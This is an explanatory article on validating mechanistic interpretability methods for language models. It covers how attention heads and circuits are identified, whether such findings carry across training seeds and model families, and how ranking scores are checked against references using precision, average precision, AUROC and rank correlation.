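# Validating methods that identify components in language models across random seeds and model families

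## What it means to identify a component, and why one model is not enough

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations inside a trained network produce those predictions, often by identifying components, which can be attention heads, neurons, learned features, or the connections between them. Identifying a component means claiming that it has a role, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. Researchers sometimes do this by hand and sometimes use a method that scores and ranks every component in the model. They have usually worked on one trained model, which leaves open whether the same claim would hold, or the same method would work, in another model.

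### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running total kept at each token position, starting with the token's vector. The layers run in order. Each has an attention stage and a block of neurons (the MLP, or multilayer perceptron), which both read from the residual stream and add their results to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the total into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

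The attention stage consists of heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model of 2019 that recurs throughout this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query for the current position and a key for every position up to and including that one, and the better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. The head then takes a weighted mix of what stands at those positions and writes it into the current position's residual stream. Within a layer the contributions simply add up:

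$$\text{output of the attention stage} = \sum_h W_O^h \, r^h$$

Here $r^h$ is the mix that head $h$ has gathered and $W_O^h$ is the matrix through which it writes.

### Roles, and one induction head followed through

In a sequence A B ... A, where A and B can be any tokens, two attention heads in different layers can together predict that B will follow the second A. At B's position, a previous-token head attends one step back and adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was A. At the second A, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, forms its query from A. This query matches the key at B's position, which now carries the information about A, so the induction head attends to B and copies it into the residual stream, raising B's logit. If A has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

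Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two observable properties. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit (copying). They measure both properties on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help predict the next token.

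Other roles have similar definitions. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, sorts heads into six classes by where their attention goes, and its companion preprint, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), uses the same classes. The table adds the name-mover head, whose definition requires a sentence containing names.

| Role | Where the attention goes | At the second A of "A B ... A" |
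|---|---|---|
| Induction | the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token | B |
| Previous-token | one position back | whatever stands just before the second A |
| Duplicate-token | an earlier occurrence of the current token | the first A |
| First-token (attention sink) | the first position | the opening token of the text |
| Self | the current position | the second A itself |
| Local | two to five positions back | the tokens there |
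| Name-mover | earlier names in the sentence | does not apply |

Language models tend to put heavy attention on the first token whatever the text contains. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain what this is useful for. Xu reports that at least 70% of heads are first-token heads in models with roughly 400 million parameters or more.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified name-mover heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Duplicate-token heads detect that John has occurred twice. Other heads steer attention away from John, and the name-movers attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output. The full explanation involves 26 heads in seven classes. A set of components that together carry out one behaviour, as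 these heads do, is called a circuit.

A role label can leave out a good deal. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats the right attention pattern as necessary for a head's function but not sufficient to establish it, since the pattern shows where information comes from but not what effect it has. Any claim about a component's role is also, at least implicitly, limited to certain inputs. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line. On ordinary text, the same head also links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words.

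### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a head matters for a behaviour by intervening on it. One such intervention, ablation, removes the head's contribution and measures how much the model's performance drops. The crude version sets the head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's average output, so they replaced the output with its average over comparable sentences.

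*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of zero ablation. Silencing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a task of predicting synthetic sequences, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed somewhat above chance. Silencing equally many randomly chosen other heads did little or no harm. The argument depends on this comparison, because removing any handful of heads might hurt a model a little.

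In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another and checks whether the model's prediction changes. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, makes this replacement only along chosen paths out of a head, to separate the head's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads. None of these interventions perfectly measures what a component normally does. In GPT-2 small, for example, some "backup" heads take over name-moving only when the regular name-mover heads are removed, so ablation can understate a head's normal role.

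### What a seed can change

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. A study of components may use such generators at several points, so "seed" can refer to different things.

The training seed determines a model's random initial weights, the random order of its training text, or both, so changing the seed produces a different model. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of openly available language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Further runs in the suite are meant to vary only the initial weights or only the data order.

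Labels stating how training runs differ need checking. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined the table of token vectors in the 160-million-parameter runs. Rows for rare tokens stay untouched until the token appears in training, so the set of untouched rows at a given moment can be used to identify the data order. Padding rows, which match no token in the data, only shrink during training and so preserve a trace of the initial weights. The paper concludes that the original runs labelled as differing in initial weights share both initialization and data order. However, its experiments on passing a trait from one of these models to another went worse than a shared initialization would predict. This matters for *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which tracked how much different kinds of text contribute over the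 course of training. It found high consistency across runs described as differing only in initial weights, and perhaps slightly less across runs with different data orders. If the first group comes from the same release, its agreement may be little evidence that the results hold across initializations.

A sampling seed determines which test prompts are used, or which random heads serve as a control in an ablation, but does not change the model. Its effect can still be sizeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), role labels agreed across draws of prompts for 77–87% of heads. The method itself can also introduce randomness. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a small auxiliary network trained to break a model's activations into features, and its initial weights are random. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) notes that such tools do not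 produce one canonical set of concepts even when they reconstruct the activations well.

The word "seed" can mean different things within one paper. In Xu's preprint, 42 is both the seed of the prompt batch and the name of one of six separately trained models, and Xu also recommends at least five "seeds" for control heads when the control effect is large. Only the training seeds give different models. Repeating a measurement with ten draws of prompts shows how steady it is on that one model.

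### Why an address does not carry over

Researchers refer to heads by layer and number. If a method picks out layer 5, head 3 in one model, a second model with the same architecture and another training seed also has a layer 5, head 3, but the two heads may share only that address. The outputs of the heads in a layer are simply added, as in the sum given earlier, so swapping all the weights of head 3 with those of head 7 would not change what the model computes. Nothing in the architecture favours one numbering over another, and which head ends up in which role depends on chance during training. Bali and colleagues make the same point about hidden units in general. The coordinates of the residual stream don't provide a common reference either. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate them, together with every matrix that reads or writes them, without changing the model's behaviour.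 Comparing the weights of two heads entry by entry therefore reveals little about whether they play the same role.

The layer number is less arbitrary, because layers run in order and an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In Pythia 1B, Xu places a previous-token head in layer 3 and an induction head in layer 4. Head numbers might also correspond to some extent between two runs that start from identical weights and differ only in data order, since head 3 begins as the same head in both. Even the layer number is of limited use for comparing models of different sizes. Wang and colleagues found two negative name-movers (heads that lower the logits of the names they attend to) in GPT-2 small, at 10.7 and 11.10. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found one active negative name-mover in the larger GPT-2 Medium, at 19.1,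 in a layer that GPT-2 small does not have.

Researchers should therefore look for the same role in a second model, and they have to test whether it is there. Xu's six training runs of a 51-million-parameter model all learned to recall a code word from earlier in the text, but each used different heads.

### The universality hypothesis

The question of whether separately trained networks develop the same parts came to language models from vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made it the last of three claims they called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen neurons that respond to curves in several different image classifiers, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and VGG19, but described this evidence as anecdotal because they had not yet compared models thoroughly enough. If this universality holds in the strongest sense,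 they wrote, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of features and consult it for each new model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few especially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. They also allowed for intermediate cases. A later vision study, *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, found that a few hundred features shared by a pair of large vision models were enough for 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both.

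*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), a peer-reviewed conference paper, distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models follow common principles but implement them with features and circuits that are to some degree arbitrary, so models share the same kinds of parts but differ in which ones they use and how they arrange them.

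Their test used small networks trained to compose group elements. The simplest case is addition on a clock with 113 hours. By their analysis, the network represents the inputs $a$ and $b$ as rotations, combines the two rotations, and scores each candidate answer $c$ in proportion to $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Many values of the frequency $\omega$ work, and a network can add up the scores from several. In other groups, irreducible representations play the role of these frequencies. Across seven groups and two architectures, with four training seeds each, all the networks followed the general scheme, but which representations they used, and how many, differed from seed to seed. Some representations were also learned more often than others. In 50 runs on the permutations of five objects, two representations appeared most often and one never appeared.

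Chughtai and colleagues took this as strong evidence for weak universality and against the strong form, and concluded that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand networks in general. That inference seems sound for their setting, where they knew the full set of possible solutions. It transfers less easily to language models, where nobody knows that set, and the paper leaves larger models to future work. Bali and colleagues still regard the choice between strong and weak universality as unresolved for language models. The practical question, raised in the plain-language summary of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, is whether two labs that train the same architecture from scratch will find the same circuits.

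### Three different claims

Identifying layer 4, head 4 of Pythia 1B as an induction head is a finding about one model, and it can be correct without implying anything about other models.

The claim that a procedure will locate the induction heads in any model is a claim about a method. Xu makes such a claim for a recipe tried on seven model configurations. The heads and how they work may differ between models, as long as the method identifies the heads correctly in each one.

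The claim that transformers in general develop induction heads is about a mechanism. Olsson and colleagues use an analysis of 34 transformers to argue for this claim and for a second one, that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. The evidence for the second claim is causal for small models without MLPs and mainly correlational for large ones.

Whether a method works across models is a separate question from whether the mechanism it identifies recurs in them. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Qwen models relied on a few localized attention heads, while in other families the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. A method that described each of these models correctly would be portable even though the mechanism is not universal. A mechanism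 might also recur in every model while a particular method misses it in some, perhaps because the method's designer set the threshold on a model with few attention sinks. In both cases the expected head is missing from the top of the ranking, so telling them apart requires an answer for each new model that does not come from the method under test.

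## Scores that rank components and the reference answers they are checked against

Checking a method on a new model requires a score for every component and a reference answer that shows which high scores are correct. Most scores come from one of three measurements: where a head's attention goes, how varied its output is, or how much the prediction changes when a researcher alters the component. Many reference answers come from the same measurements, so a good match between score and reference is limited evidence that the method is valid.

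### Scores from attention patterns

The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention from the second A of "A B ... A" to the B. Computing it requires only the attention weights and prompts in which the position of B is known. Luger and colleagues compute the same average on ordinary text instead of random tokens and call it the induction score. Both versions require the two As to be the same token, so heads that match more loosely score low. In Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, one head matches rhymes instead of repeated tokens. It attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copies what it finds, as an ordinary induction head does. Other heads match words across languages, or a word with its opposite. The score also doesn't measure copying, which is the second half of Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head.

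Selectivity, the score that Xu uses for all six attention classes, compares a head's attention with an even spread:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of target positions. Xu's induction prompts have 256 tokens and one target, so a head that puts 20% of its attention on B scores 51. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the same 20% would score 205. A fixed cut-off therefore becomes easier to pass as texts get longer.

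Xu assigns a head to the class in which its selectivity is highest, if that selectivity is at least 30×. To choose heads for ablation, Xu requires 50× for induction heads and 100× for previous-token heads, whose values are much higher. The 50× figure comes from Pythia 410M, where ablating every head above it reduced accuracy on the induction prompts to zero. Xu then applied it to the other models and later checked how well it fit three of them. It was slightly strict for Pythia 1B, where three heads pass 50× and six pass 30×, and ablating all six does a little more damage than ablating only the three.

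Under the printed formula, selectivity cannot exceed 255 when there is one target among 256 tokens, yet Xu reports 681 for an induction head in a 124-million-parameter model and about 98 million for a previous-token head in Pythia 1B. Such values are possible if the denominator is the head's average attention to the other positions, which is how Xu calculates the ratio for the 51-million-parameter model. Under that definition, a head needs about 16% of its attention on B to reach 50×, and the ratio grows without limit as attention to the other positions approaches zero. Anyone who reimplements the method from the printed formula could therefore get a different list of heads.

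Giving each head a single label can also hide its other roles. Head 11.14 of Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287× for the first token and 124× for induction. By its highest value it is an attention sink, but ablating it alone halves the model's accuracy on induction. In models with many attention sinks, Xu therefore screens all heads for one role at a time, regardless of which class scores highest.

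### The spectral score

Xu's spectral score estimates how many different directions a head's output takes over a set of prompts. The calculation starts with the head's output vector at one position in each of $N$ prompts and stacks these vectors into a matrix with $N$ rows. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of this matrix measure how much of the output lies along each of several perpendicular directions. Squaring them and dividing by the total gives shares that add up to 1, and the participation ratio is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

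$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares are 100, 1, 1 and 1, so the first direction has a share of 0.971 and each of the others 0.0097. The entropy is 0.164 and the participation ratio is 1.18, which is close to the value of 1 for a head that writes in only one direction. If all four singular values are equal, each share is 0.25, the entropy is $\ln 4$ and the participation ratio is 4. Multiplying every singular value by ten leaves the shares unchanged, so the score does not depend on how strongly the head writes. Many authors use the same name for $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which gives 1.06 in the first case and 4 in the second, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

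To rank heads, Xu adds up the ratio over the checkpoints saved during training:

$$I = \sum_t \max(\mathrm{PR}_t - 1,\, 0)\;\Delta \log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

With natural logarithms, a head that stays at 4 while the number of training tokens grows tenfold adds $3 \times \ln 10$, or 6.9, and a head that stays at 1.18 adds 0.4. The logarithm gives growth from ten million to a hundred million tokens the same weight as growth from ten billion to a hundred billion, so early training weighs heavily. Taking the maximum with zero has no effect, because the exponential of an entropy is never below 1. It therefore cannot keep noisy values at initialization from dominating the sum, contrary to what Xu writes.

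Heads in the first layer of the Pythia models start with high ratios, near 60, and fall to between 2 and 30. Ranking by spread (the largest ratio minus the smallest) puts these heads at the top, and Xu finds that the sum over training ranks them lower. However, Xu picked heads by spread for the six runs of the 51-million-parameter model, so the results on training seeds and those on larger models use different statistics.

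Xu presents the spectral score as needing no labels, since nobody has to say in advance which heads matter, and the calculation uses no gradients. But it does use the outputs at what Xu calls the task-relevant query position, so the researcher has to supply the task and the place where the answer is due. For the 51-million-parameter model, this is the point where the model has to produce the code word, in 2,000 prompts written to test that. Four heads of one run stood out there, with ratios that rose from about 2 to about 22 as the model learned the task. That result does not show that the same heads would stand out at arbitrary positions in ordinary text.

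The score also requires saved checkpoints, which many developers do not release. For models without them, Xu suggests using the final checkpoint and several subsets of the prompts. Some kinds of head will score low regardless of their importance. For example, a head that writes a varying amount along a single direction has a participation ratio of 1, even if that amount depends closely on the text. A high score also does not indicate which role a head has. In the one-billion-parameter models, the top-ranked heads are mostly in the first two layers and respond to content in some general way.

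### Causal scores and their approximations

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, work with pairs of prompts, such as one that names Barcelona and asks for its country and another that does the same for Beijing. They patch one component at a time from the second prompt into the first and record the change in the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the negative log probability of the correct answer, Spain):

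$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}(\text{first prompt, with } n \text{ patched}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{first prompt})$$

A component's score is the size of its average effect over all prompt pairs. Calculating it requires a separate run of the model for each component on each pair. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B (a Google DeepMind language model) has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, counting each neuron separately at every position.

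Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. It multiplies the change in the component's activation by the slope of the loss at the original value:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n_{\text{second}} - n_{\text{first}}\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

Computing this estimate for all components takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, and Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which it can badly underestimate a component's effect.

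A linear estimate of a component's effect can be inaccurate when attention is saturated. When only one key changes, the attention weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. Suppose the input to that curve is 8 on the first prompt and −2 on the second. The true weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, but the slope at 8 is so small that the linear estimate predicts a fall of only 0.003. The estimate can also be inaccurate when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. If these effects are 1.00 and −0.90, the true total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% changes it to −0.99 and reduces the estimated total to 0.01.

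Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and uses the linear estimate only for the steps after that. To reduce cancellation, it repeats the gradient calculation once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts' values. Researchers can also apply any of these methods to edges, the connections from one component to another.

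Causal scores need a set of prompt pairs and a measure of success, and both choices partly define the behaviour under study. The scores do not show what a component does. Because they test components one at a time, they can also miss heads that stand in for one another, such as the backup name-movers in GPT-2 small. Averaging over prompts can hide a component that matters on only a few of them, as Kramár and colleagues saw with a few components that responded to one particular name.

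### Labels as reference answers

The easiest reference answer to produce is a list of heads with their roles. A researcher can generate one for any model by applying a selectivity cut-off, or compile one by hand from detailed experiments, as Wang and colleagues did for the name task in GPT-2 small. Hand-made lists have more evidence behind each head, but they can change when someone repeats the work.

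Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, used Wang and colleagues' list to test scores that depend only on a model's weights. They replaced one of the three duplicate-token heads, 0.10, with head 0.5, which scored highest when they repeated the measurement. They also labeled previous-token and induction heads that ranked in the top ten for those roles but were missing from the original list. A method's agreement with the known heads of GPT-2 small can therefore depend on which version of the list a researcher uses.

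The scores they tested apply to pairs of heads. The older composition score multiplies the weight matrices of an earlier and a later head and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. A few dominant directions can determine its value. The projection kernel compares the whole range of directions that one head writes with the whole range that another reads. If $\theta_i$ are the angles between these two subspaces, it equals

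$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_i \cos^2\theta_i,$$

which runs from 0 for no overlap to 64 for complete overlap in GPT-2 small. Because both scores need no prompts, their results don't depend on a choice of text.

The strongest links under the projection kernel connected labelled heads more often than those under the composition score. The two scores had rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89 over all pairs of heads, but between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs that either score placed in its top 3%. A high correlation over all components is therefore weak evidence that two methods rank the same components highest.

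### Exhaustive patching as a reference

Kramár and colleagues wanted a reference that did not depend on human judgement, so they treated the results of activation patching as the truth and tested how quickly faster methods could reproduce them. Their measure, the cost of verified recall, is the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the $K$ components with the largest true effects. It counts the passes used to compute the estimates and to patch components one by one, in the estimated order, until all $K$ have been found. A perfect ordering would need only $K$ patches, but if the last of the ten largest components is at position 400, finding all ten takes 400. A single underestimated component can therefore add hundreds of patches, while each false alarm adds only one.

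They tried this on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. AtP\* beat plain attribution patching, which beat every other approach they tested, including patching in random order, in fixed blocks and in random subsets. Both were only somewhat less effective on a pair of prompts taken at random from a text collection. The best variant depended on the setting. Over many prompt pairs, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons; for attention components, they recommend only the correction for saturated attention, because cancellation tends to average out.

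The tests covered several sizes but a single model family, and only a few prompt pairs or sets of pairs. Kramár and colleagues expect the results to carry over to other families but say they can't rule out different behaviour there. To check the estimate on a new model, they suggest setting aside the top-ranked components and patching random subsets of the rest. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of anything the estimate missed and takes much less compute than patching every component.

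### Planted circuits

Exhaustive patching shows which components have an effect when patched, but nobody knows whether those components form the circuit that an ordinary language model really uses. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training 86 small transformers to contain circuits they had specified beforehand. For 85 of them, they started from simple programs that a tool called Tracr compiles into transformer weights. The other implements a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' name circuit.

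Tracr produces weights that are mostly zero and look nothing like those of a trained model, so Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to carry out the same programs. They assigned each step of a program to a particular component, usually a randomly chosen head in the corresponding layer. During training, they repeatedly replaced that component's activation with its value from another input and rewarded the model for giving the answer the program would give after the same replacement. They also replaced the activations of components outside the circuit and penalized any change in the output. Without this penalty, those components still affected the answer.

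Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods on 16 of these models using the AUROC over edges, which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and checks the effect, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. Earlier tests against circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. Gupta and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients. They conclude that these two methods are equally good on these tasks, but with 16 models the test may have been too weak to show a difference.

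Plain attribution patching did poorly, possibly because the models' gradients were unusually small after such strict training. If so, the weakness is specific to the benchmark and may not matter elsewhere. The planted circuits are also an imperfect reference, because some components outside them affected the output when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero. The models are also tiny, and each carries out only one algorithm. Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement because they reason that a method that fails on it will not succeed on a large language model.

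### How the methods compare across models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, published in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICML, compared methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Their measure starts with faithfulness. A researcher keeps the circuit $\mathcal{C}$, gives every other part of the model $\mathcal{N}$ its activation from a contrasting prompt, and calculates

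$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the contrasting prompt's answer, and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, the model with everything replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit under test, then $f$ is 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size, for circuits that contain 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1, since a circuit made only of helpful components may do better than the full model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it rises whether a circuit does better or worse than the model, and 0 is best. The table gives the CMD on the two tasks that covered at least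 three models. A dash means the method needed too much compute to run.

| Method | Names: GPT-2 | Names: Qwen | Names: Gemma | Names: Llama | Choice: Qwen | Choice: Gemma | Choice: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.36 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
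| The same, integrated over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| The same, integrated over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

On every model and task, the three gradient methods for edges had a lower CMD than node attribution patching and information flow routes. Node methods are at a disadvantage because keeping one node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges.

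The ranking of the top methods changed between models. On the multiple-choice task, a different method came first on each of the three models. These differences are small, and the table gives no error margins, so some of the changes may be noise. Exact edge patching was best for the name task on GPT-2 but far behind on Qwen, a change too large to dismiss as noise. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is so slow, or that the effects of changing edges one at a time poorly predict the effect of changing many together.

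They also tested a model with a planted name circuit, built on the InterpBench approach. Exact edge patching scored an AUROC of 0.28, well below chance, while the activation version of integrated gradients reached 0.81. This casts doubt on treating exact patching as the ground truth, although Kramár and colleagues patched individual components rather than edges.

The choice of measure can also reverse the order. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists CPR scores for the same models. On the multiple-choice task, integrated gradients over inputs beat the best node method by 1.16 to 0.77 on Qwen but lost to the node method by 1.87 to 1.05 on Llama.

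Three teams entered new methods in this open competition, which used MIB's hidden test data. One entry averaged the scores of four existing methods. It had the highest CPR for the name task on both GPT-2 (2.43) and Qwen (1.88, tied with a simpler average), but its team submitted no results for the two larger models. Another entry discarded edges whose effect changed sign when the team resampled the training prompts. It matched or nearly matched the best CMD on the name task for all four models, but its CMD for multiple choice on Llama was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching. The third entry scored whole paths through the model. Its CMD on the name task was 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen, which is not far from random. Arad and colleagues describe all the submissions as equal to or better than the strongest earlier methods, but the third entry's scores contradict this.

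Success on GPT-2 small was therefore a poor predictor of success on Qwen for two quite different methods. The benchmark includes only one trained model of each kind, so it can't show whether model family, model size or chance during training caused this.

### When the score and the reference measure the same thing

Suppose a method ranks heads by their attention to B, and the reference counts every head with a selectivity above 50× as an induction head. On any model with enough such heads, nearly all the top-ranked heads will match the reference, whether or not they contribute to the prediction. This shows little more than that two versions of the same measurement agree.

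Xu's spectral score is less circular, since the participation ratio is based on a head's output and the labels are based on its attention. The two are still related, because a head that attends to different content in each prompt will usually produce varied outputs, and Xu measures both on the same batch of prompts. The reference is also lenient, because a head counts as correct if it fits any of the six classes. On Pythia 410M, 90% of the 30 top-ranked heads passed this test, but only 3 of the model's 11 induction heads were among them.

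Ablation is a stricter check than pattern labels. Xu ablated the six top-ranked heads of a 124-million-parameter model one at a time and measured the model's accuracy on induction. Three were induction heads, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The other three were previous-token heads, and removing any one of them lowered it by at most 1 point. All six count as correct under pattern labels. Ablating heads one at a time can understate the importance of previous-token heads, however, because they can matter more when several are removed together.

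A causal reference can be circular too. Attribution patching approximates activation patching, so comparing the two shows how good the approximation is, but not whether activation patching finds the right components. In MIB, methods that used contrasting prompts to find circuits did better than methods that used average activations, which Mueller and colleagues expected because the test itself uses contrasting prompts. Xu's 50× cut-off has the same problem on Pythia 410M. Xu chose it because ablating the heads above it removed induction in that model, so that result cannot also count as an independent test of the cut-off.

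Planted circuits come closest to an independent reference answer because their designers know the circuit before any discovery method runs. But training the models by replacing activations may favour discovery methods that also replace them, and planted circuits exist only in models made for the purpose. For an ordinary model trained from a new seed, a researcher can check a pattern score against patching or ablation on prompts not used for the ranking. A ranking can fail this check, but passing it doesn't establish the true circuit.

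## Precision at k and other measures of agreement

After scoring every component, a researcher has to choose how to measure the agreement between the scores and a reference set of correct components. Common measures can give very different results for the same ranking. Each also has a chance level, which is the average value for a random ranking. A precision of 90% is far above chance if one head in ten counts as correct, but only slightly above chance if eight in ten do.

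### Precision and recall

Precision at $k$ and recall at $k$ start from the same count and divide it by different totals:

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{\text{correct components in the top } k}{k}, \qquad \text{recall at } k = \frac{\text{correct components in the top } k}{\text{all correct components}}$$

Suppose a model has ten heads, three of them correct, and a method ranks the correct ones 1st, 3rd and 8th. The top five include two correct heads, so precision at 5 is 2/5, or 40%, and recall at 5 is 2/3, or 67%. A random ranking would average 30% precision, the base rate, and 50% recall, because the top five are half of all the heads. The method beats chance on both measures, though not by much.

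Precision matters most when studying the top few heads by hand, because time spent on irrelevant heads is wasted. Recall matters more when ablating a whole circuit, since any heads the method missed may keep the behaviour going.

The choice of $k$ also limits how high either measure can go. Pythia 410M has 384 heads, and 11 of them pass Xu's 50× cut-off for induction. If only those 11 count as correct, even a perfect ranking has a precision at 30 of 37% (11 of 30) and a recall at 5 of 45% (5 of 11).

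Both measures assume that the method produces one ranking, so that the top 30 contain the top 10. Some methods instead choose a set of heads jointly. *BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) searched Qwen3 models for heads that could be restricted to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Many of the heads it selected when it had to restrict half of all heads were not selected when it had to restrict more. With such a method, a researcher has to rerun the search for each $k$ and can infer little about precision at 30 from precision at 10.

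### Measures over the whole ranking

Average precision removes the need to pick a single $k$. It takes the precision at each rank where a correct component appears and averages these values. If $R$ components are correct and $r_j$ is the rank of the $j$-th one found,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\frac{j}{r_j}$$

In the ten-head example, average precision is $(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/8)/3$, or 0.68. Its maximum is 1, and its chance level in a long list is close to the base rate. Correct components near the top contribute most, so the measure suits a researcher who wants to know whether the correct ones come early.

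The AUROC, which Gupta and colleagues used for edges, works for any components. It considers every pair of one correct and one incorrect component, and is the share of pairs in which the correct one ranks higher. The ten-head example has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the correct head ranks higher in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.71. Random rankings average 0.5 whatever the base rate, so the AUROC is easier to compare between models than precision. But it is noisy when there are few correct components. With 11 correct heads among 384, random rankings will usually score between about 0.32 and 0.68.

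A method can also have a high AUROC when its top-ranked components are all wrong. If a method places the 11 induction heads of Pythia 410M at ranks 31 to 41, each one ranks above 343 of the 373 other heads, so the AUROC is 0.92. But the average precision is only 0.16, and precision at 30 is zero, so someone who examined the first 30 heads would find no induction heads.

Rank correlation compares two complete orderings and doesn't need labels. Spearman's version uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each component:

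$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. With 144 heads, unrelated orderings usually score between −0.17 and 0.17. The measure weights every component equally, including the hundreds that nobody would examine. This is why Yamagiwa and colleagues' two scores could agree closely over all pairs of heads but not on the strongest pairs.

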